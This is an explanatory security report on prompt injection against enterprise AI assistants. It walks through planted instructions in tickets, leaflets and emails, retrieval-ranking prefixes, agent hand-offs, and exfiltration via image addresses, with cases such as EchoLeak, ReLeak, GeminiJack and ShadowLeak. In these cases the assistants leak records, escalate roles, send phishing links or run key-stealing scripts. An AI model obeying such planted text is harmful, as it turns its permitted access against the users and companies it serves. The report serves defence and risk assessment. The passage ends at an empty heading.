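# Security risks of AI assistants connected to HR records, customer databases, payments and release pipelines

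## How an assistant is connected to company systems, and what prompt injection is

A growing number of companies connect a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to their own records and software. The resulting assistant answers questions about internal documents, looks up customers, drafts and sends email, and in some firms issues refunds or changes code. CSC Isle of Man, the island's government cyber security centre, says organisations give assistants access to systems including human resources (HR), finance, service desks and customer relationship management (CRM), which holds customer and sales data. But an LLM takes its instructions as ordinary text, and much of the text these assistants read comes from people outside the company. Someone who can get an assistant to read their text can sometimes make it misuse its access, without stealing a password or breaking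 into a server.

### The parts of a connected assistant

On its own the model reads text and produces text. Everything else comes from the ordinary software around it, the host program.

The company that sets up the assistant, called the operator, writes standing instructions that describe the assistant's job and the rules it should follow. These instructions are called the system prompt, and the host program places them at the start of every conversation. In retrieval, the host program searches the company's files for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the text the model reads.

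A tool is a function the assistant can call, such as querying a database, sending an email or issuing a refund. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a call as follows. The model receives a description of each tool and produces a structured request with the tool's name and the values to fill in. The host program runs the request and returns the result to the model, where it may influence the next step. The paper counts harmless lookups as tool calls, as well as payments. It also cites a count of 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to models. In that count, a rising share of the tools act on the world.

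Each tool uses a login. When the host program queries a database, it does so under an account, and the database checks what that account may do. What can go wrong depends heavily on whether the account belongs to the employee or to the assistant. Surapani and colleagues distinguish two checks that people often confuse. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that particular request is allowed. A valid login authenticates the request, but it doesn't establish that someone entitled to a customer's record wanted it fetched for that purpose at that time.

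### One ticket, step by step

In an invented example, an online shop's support desk uses an assistant with one tool for looking up customers and their orders, one for emailing customers, and one for issuing refunds. A customer writes in to say that a lamp arrived broken, and gives the order number. A support worker opens the ticket and asks the assistant to deal with it.

1. The host program assembles one long text from the system prompt, the descriptions of the three tools, the worker's request and the customer's ticket.
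2. The model processes that text and produces a structured request to look up the order.
3. The host program sends the query to the database under the lookup tool's login. The database confirms that this login may read orders and returns the record, with the customer's name, address and purchases.
4. The host program adds the record to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer version.
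5. The model produces a request to the email tool, containing an apology and an offer to replace the lamp. The host program sends the email, adds a confirmation to the text and runs the model a last time, for a short note to the worker.

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) writes this loop as *c*ₖ = *c*ₖ₋₁ ⊕ τₖ. Here *c* is the context, which is everything the model receives as input, τₖ is the record of round *k* (the model's reasoning, the call it made and the result), and ⊕ means "append", so nothing is removed between rounds. The system prompt, the worker's request, the stranger's ticket and the database record all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that LLMs process. An operator can put a label before the ticket to mark it as a customer's words, but the label is also made of tokens in that sequence.

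Because the context only grows, text planted early gets several chances to work. Wen and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks, with no defence in place. In four-round tasks, attacks introduced in the first round succeeded 60.53% of the time, compared with 15.38% for those introduced in the second and 5.88% in the third. Part of this decline is probably because text that arrives later has fewer remaining calls to redirect.

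### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Suppose the ticket contains a second paragraph with instructions for the assistant to look up a different customer and include that person's address in the reply. The model may well ignore them. If it follows them, the lookup tool performs an ordinary lookup and the email tool sends an ordinary reply to someone who wrote to the shop. Both logins are valid and neither tool has a software flaw. The shop lacks a check that the customer being looked up is the one who wrote in.

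This is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not authorise. The injection is direct if the person using the assistant types the text, and indirect if the text is in content that the assistant reads. The ticket is an indirect injection because the support worker was using the assistant and the customer wrote something it would read. If the shop had put the same assistant in a chat window for customers, the same paragraph would have been a direct injection. This distinction matters less for the shop's security than the fact that an outsider wrote the text. Untrusted content is any text that someone outside the company, or without the relevant authority, can write and the assistant will read.

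Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection to the research literature in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. They pointed out that once an application retrieves outside material, a stranger can attack other people's assistants without using them directly, and they compared processing such material to running arbitrary code. Their list of delivery routes included web pages and documents that an application would later retrieve, emails sent to an assistant that reads the inbox, text that users copy and paste without looking closely, and instructions hidden in images. The attacks were research demonstrations against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and applications the team had built itself. The models are long out of date, but the list of routes remains much more relevant.

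People use the term "prompt injection" differently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* limits it to text from a third party, which excludes the direct form. The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term, complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that many people now use it for jailbreaking, where a user gets a model to produce output that its maker forbids. He thinks the confusion is harmful because developers who equate the two conclude that prompt injection may embarrass the model's vendor but isn't a problem for them.

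The planted text has also changed. Early examples were blunt commands, which newer models follow less often. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. It cites a 2025 example from outside researchers, an email written as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. The attack worked in half of the tests that used one specific user request. Such a message contains few suspicious phrases for a filter to detect. OpenAI compares the filter's task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

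### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that take commands in the language SQL. A vulnerable website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, so if the visitor typed a fragment of SQL, the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with blanks in it and supplying the visitor's text separately, as values for the blanks. The database never interprets those values as commands, whatever they contain.

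In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, technical director David C argues that many engineers are wrong to expect a similar fix for assistants. A database engine processes commands and values separately, so engineers can enforce a boundary between them. Inside an LLM, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". The model predicts the most likely continuation of all the text so far, which includes both the operator's rules and the stranger's ticket. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, mark the data, or scan for attacks, but these methods all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in solving the problem, wrote in December 2025 that it is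 "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.

The best argument against him comes from work on training. Wen and colleagues describe methods such as StruQ and SecAlign, which teach a model to obey text in an instruction slot and ignore commands in a data slot. This resembles a parameterised query, but without the same guarantee. A database engine always keeps values out of the command, whereas a trained model ignores commands in the data slot only with some probability, and an attacker can keep rephrasing them. Other designs keep untrusted text away from any model that can call tools, which restores some real separation but makes the system less flexible.

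Securing the database does not help either. Even if the invented shop uses parameterised queries throughout, the planted paragraph still causes a well-formed query with a customer number in the right place, and the only problem is that the attacker chose the number.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this situation its name in computer security, using a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user could not have overwritten that file directly, but the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing data was lost.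 Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from both the user and the system, and could not specify which it was using for a given write.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of a requester who has less. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines an assistant as a confused deputy when it fetches a resource that it is permitted to access but the user is not. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the HR database asks for everyone's salaries and gets an answer because the assistant has access.

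The support ticket does not quite fit the formula, because the user is the support worker, who may be allowed to look up any customer. *Silent Egress* (2026) distinguishes the classic case, where it is unclear whom the deputy serves, from the LLM case, where it is unclear what the user intended because the model cannot reliably tell the user's request from instructions in the content it fetched. Limiting the assistant to the user's permissions would therefore stop the salary request but not the ticket attack.

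Hardy's solution was for the user to pass the compiler a capability, a single object that both identifies the file and grants the right to write to it. This works because a programmer can specify in the compiler's code whose authority each write uses. No such code exists for a model that chooses its next action from text mixing instructions and data. David C therefore calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and advises companies to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a cure.

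### Data theft, and damage that needs no way out

Willison reduces data theft to three conditions: the assistant has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. The shop's assistant meets all three in its normal work because it reads customer records, reads tickets, and sends email. The way out, or exfiltration channel, can be much less obvious than an email. Any tool that fetches a web address or loads an image can send data out inside the address, and so can a link that the user clicks.

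Willison lists fourteen products and features in which this kind of attack worked between April 2023 and February 2025, including Slack, Amazon Q and Microsoft Copilot. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, so the models mostly remained as likely to follow planted text as before. The three conditions make theft possible but do not guarantee it. OpenAI says most of the attempts it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, though this is a vendor's account of its own product.

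An attack that moves money or changes records does not need the third condition. Suppose the paragraph in the ticket had told the assistant to refund an order that arrived undamaged. The shop's own payment system would have sent the money to the customer. The attacker does not need to learn anything, because the harm is done once the tool has run. The same is true of deleting an order or changing a bank account number.

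Meta's "Rule of Two" is meant to cover both kinds of harm. Under the rule, as Willison (2025) reports in *New prompt injection papers*, an unsupervised assistant should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. Willison welcomed the addition of "change state", but objected in an update to the same post that untrustworthy input and the power to change things can together cause harm even when the assistant has no access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any system that matters, private or not. On his reading, a refund tool is a sensitive system, so the shop's assistant has all three properties even if it never sees a customer record.

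This suggests that much of the damage consists of actions that the assistant had permission to take, a claim that real cases can test. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) states, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that authorised actions can cause harm in combination even when none is harmful alone. In an extreme example from *Who Is Your Agent Serving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), planted text added no permissions and took no data, but steered a personal assistant towards one supplier's product. In one test environment, the share of simulated users who authorised that choice rose by an average of 77.4 percentage points.

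"Permission" here means only that the system receiving the call accepted it under the ordinary rights of the login behind the tool, whether or not the company would have approved. Each step of an attack either was permitted in this sense or needed a conventional software flaw, and cases that succeeded mainly because of a flaw count against the claim. Where the claim holds, patching servers and resetting passwords do not remove the danger, and a company has to plan for what David C describes as the worst case, an attacker with direct access to the assistant's tools.

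## Whose permissions the assistant acts with

A company planning for an attacker who controls the assistant's tools has to know what those tools can do, which depends largely on the login they use. Two assistants with the same model and system prompt might use different logins, one exposing a single personnel file and the other every file in the firm.

### What an injected instruction can reach

An injected instruction can cause an action only if one of the assistant's tools offers that action, the login behind the tool permits it, and any checks outside the model let it through. If *T*, *L* and *C* are the sets of actions that meet each condition, the reachable actions are *R* = *T* ∩ *L* ∩ *C*. An action includes the values that go with it, so opening employee 212's file and opening employee 213's file are different actions, and a login may permit only one of them.

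A check outside the model is ordinary code, or a person, that examines a call before it runs, such as a rule in the host program that large refunds need a manager's confirmation. The system prompt is not such a check. Telling the assistant there to discuss only the user's own file may make a bad call less likely, but it removes nothing from *R*. *R* therefore measures how much a successful injection could do, not how often injections succeed.

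In practice *L* is often much larger than the job requires. *When AI Agents Take Actions* (Willing, 2026), a trade-press article on customer service, describes developers in a hurry who give an assistant broad access to the CRM or billing system. An assistant that only needs to read a customer's balance then has a login that can also edit it. If none of the assistant's tools can edit the balance, an injected instruction cannot use the extra permission, but someone who steals the login can.

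The password-management company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in mid-2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026), at about four in ten of the organisations, assistants (which vendors mostly call "agents") could reach data they weren't approved to access. One respondent, who mentioned no attacker, described an assistant that pulled data from the wrong system because its permissions were too broad. This led to inaccurate reports that took a while to trace.

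### One planted sentence, three logins

A hypothetical firm of 8,000 people has an HR assistant that answers staff questions about leave, pay and benefits. The assistant has one tool that opens a personnel file by employee number and another that sends email. An employee asks it to summarise a leaflet from an outside pension provider. Someone has planted an instruction in the leaflet to collect personnel files and email them to an outside address, and the assistant follows it.

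Under delegated access, the assistant acts with the permissions of the person using it. If an employee can open only her own HR file, the HR system returns that file to the assistant and rejects requests for the other 7,999. The firm can also limit the assistant to the subset of her permissions that its job requires. The assistant could then read her file but not change her bank details, even though she can.

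A shared service account is a single login that the assistant uses for everyone. Any of the 8,000 employees might ask a question, so the firm lets this login open all 8,000 HR files. The HR system receives a valid request from an authorised program and returns whichever file is named in the request.

The helper might also run on the login of the employee who built it, no matter who is using it. Suppose an HR manager for a division of 600 people built the helper in an automation tool and shared it with the whole firm. The planted sentence can then get the helper to open any of the 600 files she can open, even if the person asking about the leaflet is a trainee in another division.

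| Login behind the helper | Files within reach | Name in the HR system's log |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated access, tightly scoped | 1 | The employee who asked about the leaflet |
| Shared service account | 8,000 | The helper's account |
| Login of the manager who built it | 600 | The manager |

The log never shows who wrote the sentence that led to the theft. Under delegated access, it at least identifies the session in which the theft happened. If the assistant uses a manager's login, the log shows the manager's name, even though the manager may have been on holiday at the time. With a shared account, the log often shows only that the "System" executed a command, as Willing notes of customer-service systems.

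The file counts are upper limits. If the tool opens one file per call and the host program stops after twenty calls, a single session can leak at most twenty files. The host program could also make the shared account almost as safe as delegated access by taking the employee number from the user's sign-in and ignoring any number the model supplies. The shared account would then open only the file of the person asking. This protection depends entirely on the host program's code, because the HR system would still return any employee's file on request.

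Delegated access does not guarantee that the sentence reaches only a few files. If an HR director who can open every file asks for the summary, the sentence reaches all 8,000 through her permissions.

Shared accounts are convenient. Each connected system has to recognise only one login, and an assistant that runs overnight has no signed-in user whose permissions it could use. Postman, which sells software for building APIs (the interfaces through which programs call each other), surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. Three in ten let assistants log in with the same credentials as any other program, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn’t caught up with agents already running* (2026). This differs slightly from using a shared service account but causes a similar problem, since the assistant has no separate identity that the company can restrict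 or cut off.

Sharing was more common at companies that call themselves "API-first", meaning that they design the interface before the software around it. The figure there was 43.2%, against 23.0% at companies that are not API-first at all. API-first companies also run many more assistants, which may explain the difference. Postman's researchers caution that the result is a correlation, and that respondents in this group are more often executives and directors, who may not know what their teams do day to day.

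Postman's first recommendation is to give every assistant its own identity, and about a third of the companies had done so. Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), based on a survey of 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK, puts the share at 17%. Gravitee sells a platform for managing such assistants, and the gap between the two figures is a reason not to rely heavily on either. A separate identity lets a company tell its assistants apart in a log and switch one off. But it does not shrink *L*. The HR helper with the shared account already has its own identity, and that identity can open 8,000 files.

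### Assistants that run on an employee's login

Assistants that employees build inside project trackers, CRMs and automation tools often run on the builder's credentials, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*. Nudge Security examined this arrangement in its *AI Adoption in Practice 2026* report. The credential may be an API key or an OAuth token. OAuth is a standard under which a person clicks "allow" and a service issues a token, a string of characters that a program can present instead of a password. The permission lasts until someone revokes it, often long after the employee has stopped using the program. Some platforms instead give an assistant its own account, and other assistants use a connection that a whole team shares.

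A sales manager who builds an assistant in a CRM gives it access to whatever he can reach. The company's logs record both his actions and the assistant's under his name, and the assistant may keep the same access after he moves to another role. Because the assistant runs inside the CRM provider's systems, security software on the manager's laptop doesn't detect it.

Organisations with at least one such assistant had a median of seven, and about 44% had more than ten. More than half ran them on two or more platforms, each with its own permission settings for a security team to check.

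These figures come from anonymised records of what Nudge's software detected at its customers, not from executives' guesses about what their staff have built. But organisations that choose to buy monitoring may not be typical. Nudge also has a commercial interest in the findings, having announced a feature for discovering such assistants in March, before the November report (Nudge Security, 2026).

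The detection method probably makes the counts too low for the organisations in the sample. Help Net Security's *Nudge Security adds browser-based discovery for shadow AI agents* (2026) explains that the product finds some assistants through the platforms' own APIs and others through a browser extension, which registers an assistant when an employee views, lists or creates it on a supported platform. The product would probably miss an assistant on an unsupported platform, or one that nobody opens in a monitored browser.

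Assistants can also keep their access after they are no longer needed. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that Arrakis Security, another vendor, analysed thousands of assistants in customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of those still enabled had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. Some may have been waiting for a quarterly task. The dormant assistants kept their credentials and connections, and an outsider could start about a quarter of them through an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts a program without verifying who sent the request.

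### Hand-offs between assistants

Some products let one assistant pass work to another, so the actions an assistant can trigger depend on the whole group. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed this on ServiceNow's assistant platform, Now Assist, in a demonstration made public in November 2025. Many companies use ServiceNow's software to handle internal support tickets.

Costello set up two of the platform's ready-made assistants so that only an administrator could use them. One reads and summarises support tickets, and the other can read, create and update records. He then created a low-privilege user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. As that user, he filed a ticket with instructions in the description. When the administrator used the first assistant on the ticket, it followed the instructions and called the second. Together they copied the contents of a confidential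 ticket into the low-privilege user's ticket, where that user could read them.

In other tests, planted text led an assistant to grant a malicious user the administrator role. Where the platform could send email, Costello also sent the contents of records outside the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

This was a researcher's demonstration, and every step in it was permitted. Unless a company configures it otherwise, Now Assist runs with the privileges of the person who started the interaction, so the assistants were allowed to open the confidential ticket on the administrator's behalf. ServiceNow confirmed to Costello that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) quoted Costello as saying that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior", defined by certain default settings.

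Nothing compared the rights of the person who wrote the ticket with those of the administrator who had it processed, and the second assistant could change a record without approval. Costello says such attacks succeed only when tools run without supervision. AppOmni also has a commercial interest, because his article promotes a monitoring product for Now Assist that the company launched on 19 November (AppOmni, 2025). But ServiceNow has confirmed the central claim about how the platform behaves.

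The hand-off left *L* unchanged, because the login had the administrator's rights throughout, but it enlarged *T* from the tools of one assistant to those of every assistant it could recruit. Default settings made this possible. Both available language models supported recruitment, assistants deployed to the same chat channel automatically joined one team, and each became visible to the others when an administrator published it. Anyone who reviewed the first assistant on its own would have found only a program that reads and summarises tickets.

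As with the shop's support ticket, delegated access gave no protection, because the person who read the ticket had more rights than the person who wrote it. If a colleague with as few privileges as the writer had read it, the system would have refused to open the confidential ticket. An attacker usually can't choose the reader, but support tickets tend to go to people with more access than those who file them.

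A hand-off can also enlarge *L*. Help Net Security notes that some of the assistants in the Arrakis data could pass a task to another assistant that runs under its own credentials. The first assistant then receives output produced with the second one's permissions, without being granted those permissions itself. Suppose the invented firm's HR helper cannot open payroll records but can put questions to a payroll assistant that can. The sentence in the pension leaflet could then expose payroll data as well, unless the payroll assistant's host program checks on whose behalf the question was asked. The HR helper, a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, would be acting through a second deputy, and a review of the HR helper's permissions would not reveal this.

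Hand-offs between assistants appear to be common, at least among larger users. In Gravitee's survey, 97% of respondents said they run assistants that call other assistants, and 40% connect to those of other organisations. Only 27% define who is accountable across the chain.

### Stealing the login itself: Salesloft Drift

An attacker who obtains the assistant's login doesn't have to fool the model. Drift, owned by the sales-software firm Salesloft, is a chat assistant that companies use to talk to their customers. According to The Record, these companies typically connect it to their data in Salesforce, a widely used CRM. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to take data from many of these companies. Investigators' accounts of the attack describe no prompt injection.

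CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* gives Salesloft's version of what happened. Between March and June, the intruders had access to the company's account on GitHub, a code-storage service. They then entered Drift's cloud environment on Amazon Web Services and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. At the time of the report, Salesloft had not explained how they got into the GitHub account or the cloud environment, so it is unclear whether they needed a software flaw or only a stolen password.

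The attackers' next steps are better documented. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 August to at least 18 August, they presented the tokens to Salesforce and exported large volumes of customer accounts, sales opportunities, user details and support cases. They then searched the data for passwords and access keys. Support cases were likely to contain some, because customers sometimes paste keys and logs into them, as Cloudflare pointed out after its own Salesforce data was stolen.

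The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google, whose researchers tracked the campaign, knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The tokens gave the attackers permission to run their queries, so the thefts did not depend on a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Larsen and colleagues advised victims to check their Salesforce logs for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user", the identity the chat assistant normally used.

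SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that Drift's customers were also trusting Salesloft's cloud, because the tokens that gave access to their data were stored there. Most customers probably saw Drift as just another approved Salesforce app, but they could have lost their records even if their own systems were perfectly secure.

The theft also shows how stealing a login differs from injecting instructions. A thief with a token calls the CRM directly, so neither the assistant's short list of tools nor the checks in its host program restrict him. *T* drops out of the formula, and *C* includes only the checks that the CRM itself performs. In the invented firm, taking the employee number from the user's sign-in would stop the planted sentence, but someone who had stolen the shared account's credentials could still request all 8,000 files. Giving the login narrower permissions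 limits both attacks.

In the Drift case, the attackers also stole tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues say the tokens could open only accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same company.

The pattern recurred in June 2026 at Klue, a market-intelligence company whose product also connects to customers' CRMs. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports that attackers got in with a long-dormant credential, altered Klue's code to collect customers' OAuth tokens, and used them to query the customers' CRMs. Klue had created the credential for a prototype integration that it later abandoned. Huntress, Recorded Future, Jamf and Tanium, most of them security vendors, confirmed unauthorised access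 to their Salesforce accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms via OAuth Tokens*.

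## Internal documents and employee records

In the invented firm, the employee gave the pension leaflet to the HR assistant herself. Many workplace assistants search for material on their own. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, answers questions by searching the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can add text to a mailbox it searches by emailing an employee.

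### How a planted message gets retrieved

A planted message can only work if the assistant's search covers the place where the message is stored. An email is searchable as soon as it arrives. An attacker can also plant a message in a shared file if the company accepts files from outside or the attacker has a low-level account at the company. Search systems for company documents normally exclude anything the user isn't allowed to open, but this does not stop a planted email, because the employee is its intended recipient.

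The message must also rank near the top for whatever the employee asks. Many systems rank by meaning, using an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a long list of numbers). Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. For a question with vector *u* and a document with vector *v*, the usual score is the cosine similarity:

sim(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

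The host program passes the *K* highest-scoring documents to the model. When *K* is 5, the planted message reaches the model only if fewer than five of the company's own documents score higher. The attacker can't see those documents, so they don't know how high the message needs to score.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, point out that earlier tests mostly skipped the retrieval step. Some put the planted text in the latest email and had the user ask about the latest email. Chang's team took 11 public search collections, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, and sampled 100 questions from each. For each question, they added one planted document and checked whether it appeared in the top five search results. Plain planted instructions never reached the top five in any collection.

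The team then put a short prefix in front of the instructions, solely to make the document score well for one chosen question. A program finds the prefix by trying many word sequences on the embedding model and concentrating on those that score best. The program needs only the access that any paying customer of the embedding service has. With OpenAI's model, the search cost about $0.21 per question. Prefixes of five to ten tokens achieved near-perfect retrieval in seven of the collections, and prefixes of about fifteen tokens typically achieved more than 80% in the harder ones.

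The size of the collection made no visible difference to whether an attempt succeeded, but how closely its genuine documents matched the question did. In a medical collection where the fifth-closest genuine document had an average similarity to the question of about 0.64, every attempt succeeded. In a large set of web passages, the fifth-closest document's similarity was about 0.82 for failed attempts and 0.75 for successful ones. A question that many company documents already answer well is therefore harder to hijack than an obscure one.

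These results depend on the attacker guessing both the question and the embedding model. A prefix built with one small open model reached the top five results only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model, although prefixes built with OpenAI's model averaged 74% across the models tested. The study also tested only embedding search. Some products also match keywords or use another model to reorder the results, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that either might weaken the attack. As a simpler defence, rewording the question before the search usually lowered retrieval by less than 10%, and the loss disappeared once the attacker prepared for several wordings.

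### From retrieval to action

In the same study, the researchers tested complete attacks on the mailbox of an employee of Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001 and whose emails later became public. They used a model to write ten questions the employee might often ask, planted one email for each question, and ran each test five times.

In the best-known result, a team of assistants using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ran a planted script that stole SSH keys (files that let their holder log in to other machines) in 80% of trials. A single GPT-4o assistant with access to the same mailbox did so in only 2% to 4%. Chang and colleagues suggest that the team was more vulnerable because the assistant that runs code receives it from a teammate and sees neither the planted email nor the user's question. Hand-offs gave the attacker more tools in the ServiceNow demonstration, but here they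 seem to have removed the context that might have led the model to refuse.

A model that refuses to run a suspicious script may still carry out harmful office tasks. The single GPT-4o assistant sent a phishing link to all of the user's contacts in at least 92% of runs.

The mailbox tests also suggest that attackers often don't need an optimised prefix. In all but one of the tasks, copying the expected question to the top of the email put it in the top five every time. In the remaining task, which tried to spread a phishing link, this method got the email retrieved 56% of the time. In tests that assumed the email had been retrieved, GPT-4o sent the link in 77% of runs. If the two stages are roughly independent, the whole attack should succeed about 0.56 × 0.77 = 43% of the time, and the measured rate was 38%. A company can therefore reduce the risk at either stage, but it learns little about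 the whole attack's success rate by testing only one.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, demonstrated in 2025. They found the vulnerability in January and published the details in June, after Microsoft had fixed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack chain and reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

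The attack began with an email, which anyone could send. The team didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they couldn't tune the text to it. Instead, they wrote one long email with sections made to look like guides to different workplace subjects, including onboarding and leave of absence. Search systems often split a long document into pieces and give each piece its own vector, so one email can match many questions. Ravia says this worked for various topics, but gives no success rate.

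The employee did not have to open the email, but she did have to ask Copilot about something that matched it. "Zero-click" here means only that she made no mistake.

| Step | Why nothing stopped it | Permitted action or flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's search finds the email | It is in the employee's own mailbox | Permitted |
| Microsoft's injection filter checks it | The text addresses a human reader and never mentions AI | Filter failure |
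| Copilot follows the email and selects sensitive data | The employee may read both the email and the data | Permitted |
| The answer includes an image at an outside address | The link filter misses one standard way of writing such an address | Software flaw |
| The browser requests the image | A Microsoft Teams service on the approved list fetches outside addresses on request | Software flaw |

Browsers load images without waiting for a click, so Copilot's web page allowed images only from a list of approved sites. The attacker's server was not on the list, but Teams was, and it passed the request on to that server. An earlier version of the attack went through SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation.

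EchoLeak could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had fetched to answer the question. If an HR officer had just asked about a colleague's sick leave, the colleague's record could have been in that context. Nothing checked whether text from outside the company should control what happened to data from inside it. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", and it is another case of Hardy's confused deputy.

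The EchoLeak attack only partly supports the claim that permitted actions cause most of the damage. The attacker reached the data entirely through permitted actions, but needed two conventional flaws to get it out. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the incident, puts more emphasis on the permitted actions, arguing that the attacker turned Copilot's normal work of combining and summarising data into a means of leaking it.

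EchoLeak's official severity scores also differ. Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both ratings describe an attack that required no account and no action by the victim.

### ReLeak, eighteen months later

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the same research team tested Copilot again. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three more zero-click chains. The researchers used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts. As before, Copilot processed an incoming email during a normal request, and Microsoft's injection filters failed to stop it. Copilot could then collect emails, documents and financial information that the employee had permission to see.

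Infosecurity Magazine gives the three ways out and the dates on which Microsoft closed them:

| Where the stolen data was placed | What sent it out | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In the address of an image in Copilot's answer | Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which fetched the address | 15 November |
| In a link inside a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that Copilot generated | Microsoft's background processing of files | 11 November |
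| In code that Copilot ran | The sandbox, an isolated environment for running code | 17 September |

The researchers reported the problems between 29 July and 20 August, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, so the last patch came about three months after the reports. The file route could send data after the chat had ended, so someone watching only the conversation could have missed the theft. The sandbox route depended on a conventional flaw, because Microsoft's documentation said the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. In the other two routes, Microsoft's own services made the outside request while doing routine work. Microsoft patched all three, so it evidently treated them as vulnerabilities.

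Each route worked on its own, but the team did not demonstrate them together. Cato knew of no affected customers, though attacks could have gone unnoticed because a request from Microsoft's servers leaves little trace on the victim's computer or company network.

Cato's researchers concluded that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its findings support a narrower one. A planted email could still direct Copilot eighteen months later, and the new fixes again blocked particular routes by which data could leave. Copilot's new abilities to create files and run code added more routes that Microsoft had to close.

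### The same weakness in other products

In December 2025, the security company Noma Security published GeminiJack, a demonstration of a similar attack on Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for searching company data. An attacker could plant instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. When an employee later ran an ordinary search, the assistant retrieved the instructions, followed them to search the connected sources, and put what it found into an image address. The employee's browser then sent the data out by requesting the image. The assistant was permitted to run these searches, but nothing checked who had written the instructions or where the image request went. In response, Google changed how the assistant handles retrieved content.

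A demonstration called ShadowLeak needed even less. It targeted users who had connected Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature for long research tasks, to Gmail. A planted email contained instructions, invisible to the reader, for the assistant to find sensitive information in the inbox and visit a web address that included it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the attack succeeded in all of the researchers' repeated controlled tests. This shows that the finished attack was reliable, but not how often an attacker's first attempt would work.

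Deep Research is supposed to read connected mail and visit websites, so the attacker did not need a faulty link filter or a forgotten entry on an approved list. The data left through one of the product's main functions, which makes ShadowLeak better evidence than EchoLeak for the claim about permitted actions, and harder to fix by repairing a component. The request also came from OpenAI's servers, so the employer's monitoring software might not have recorded it.

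### SearchLeak and ChatMate

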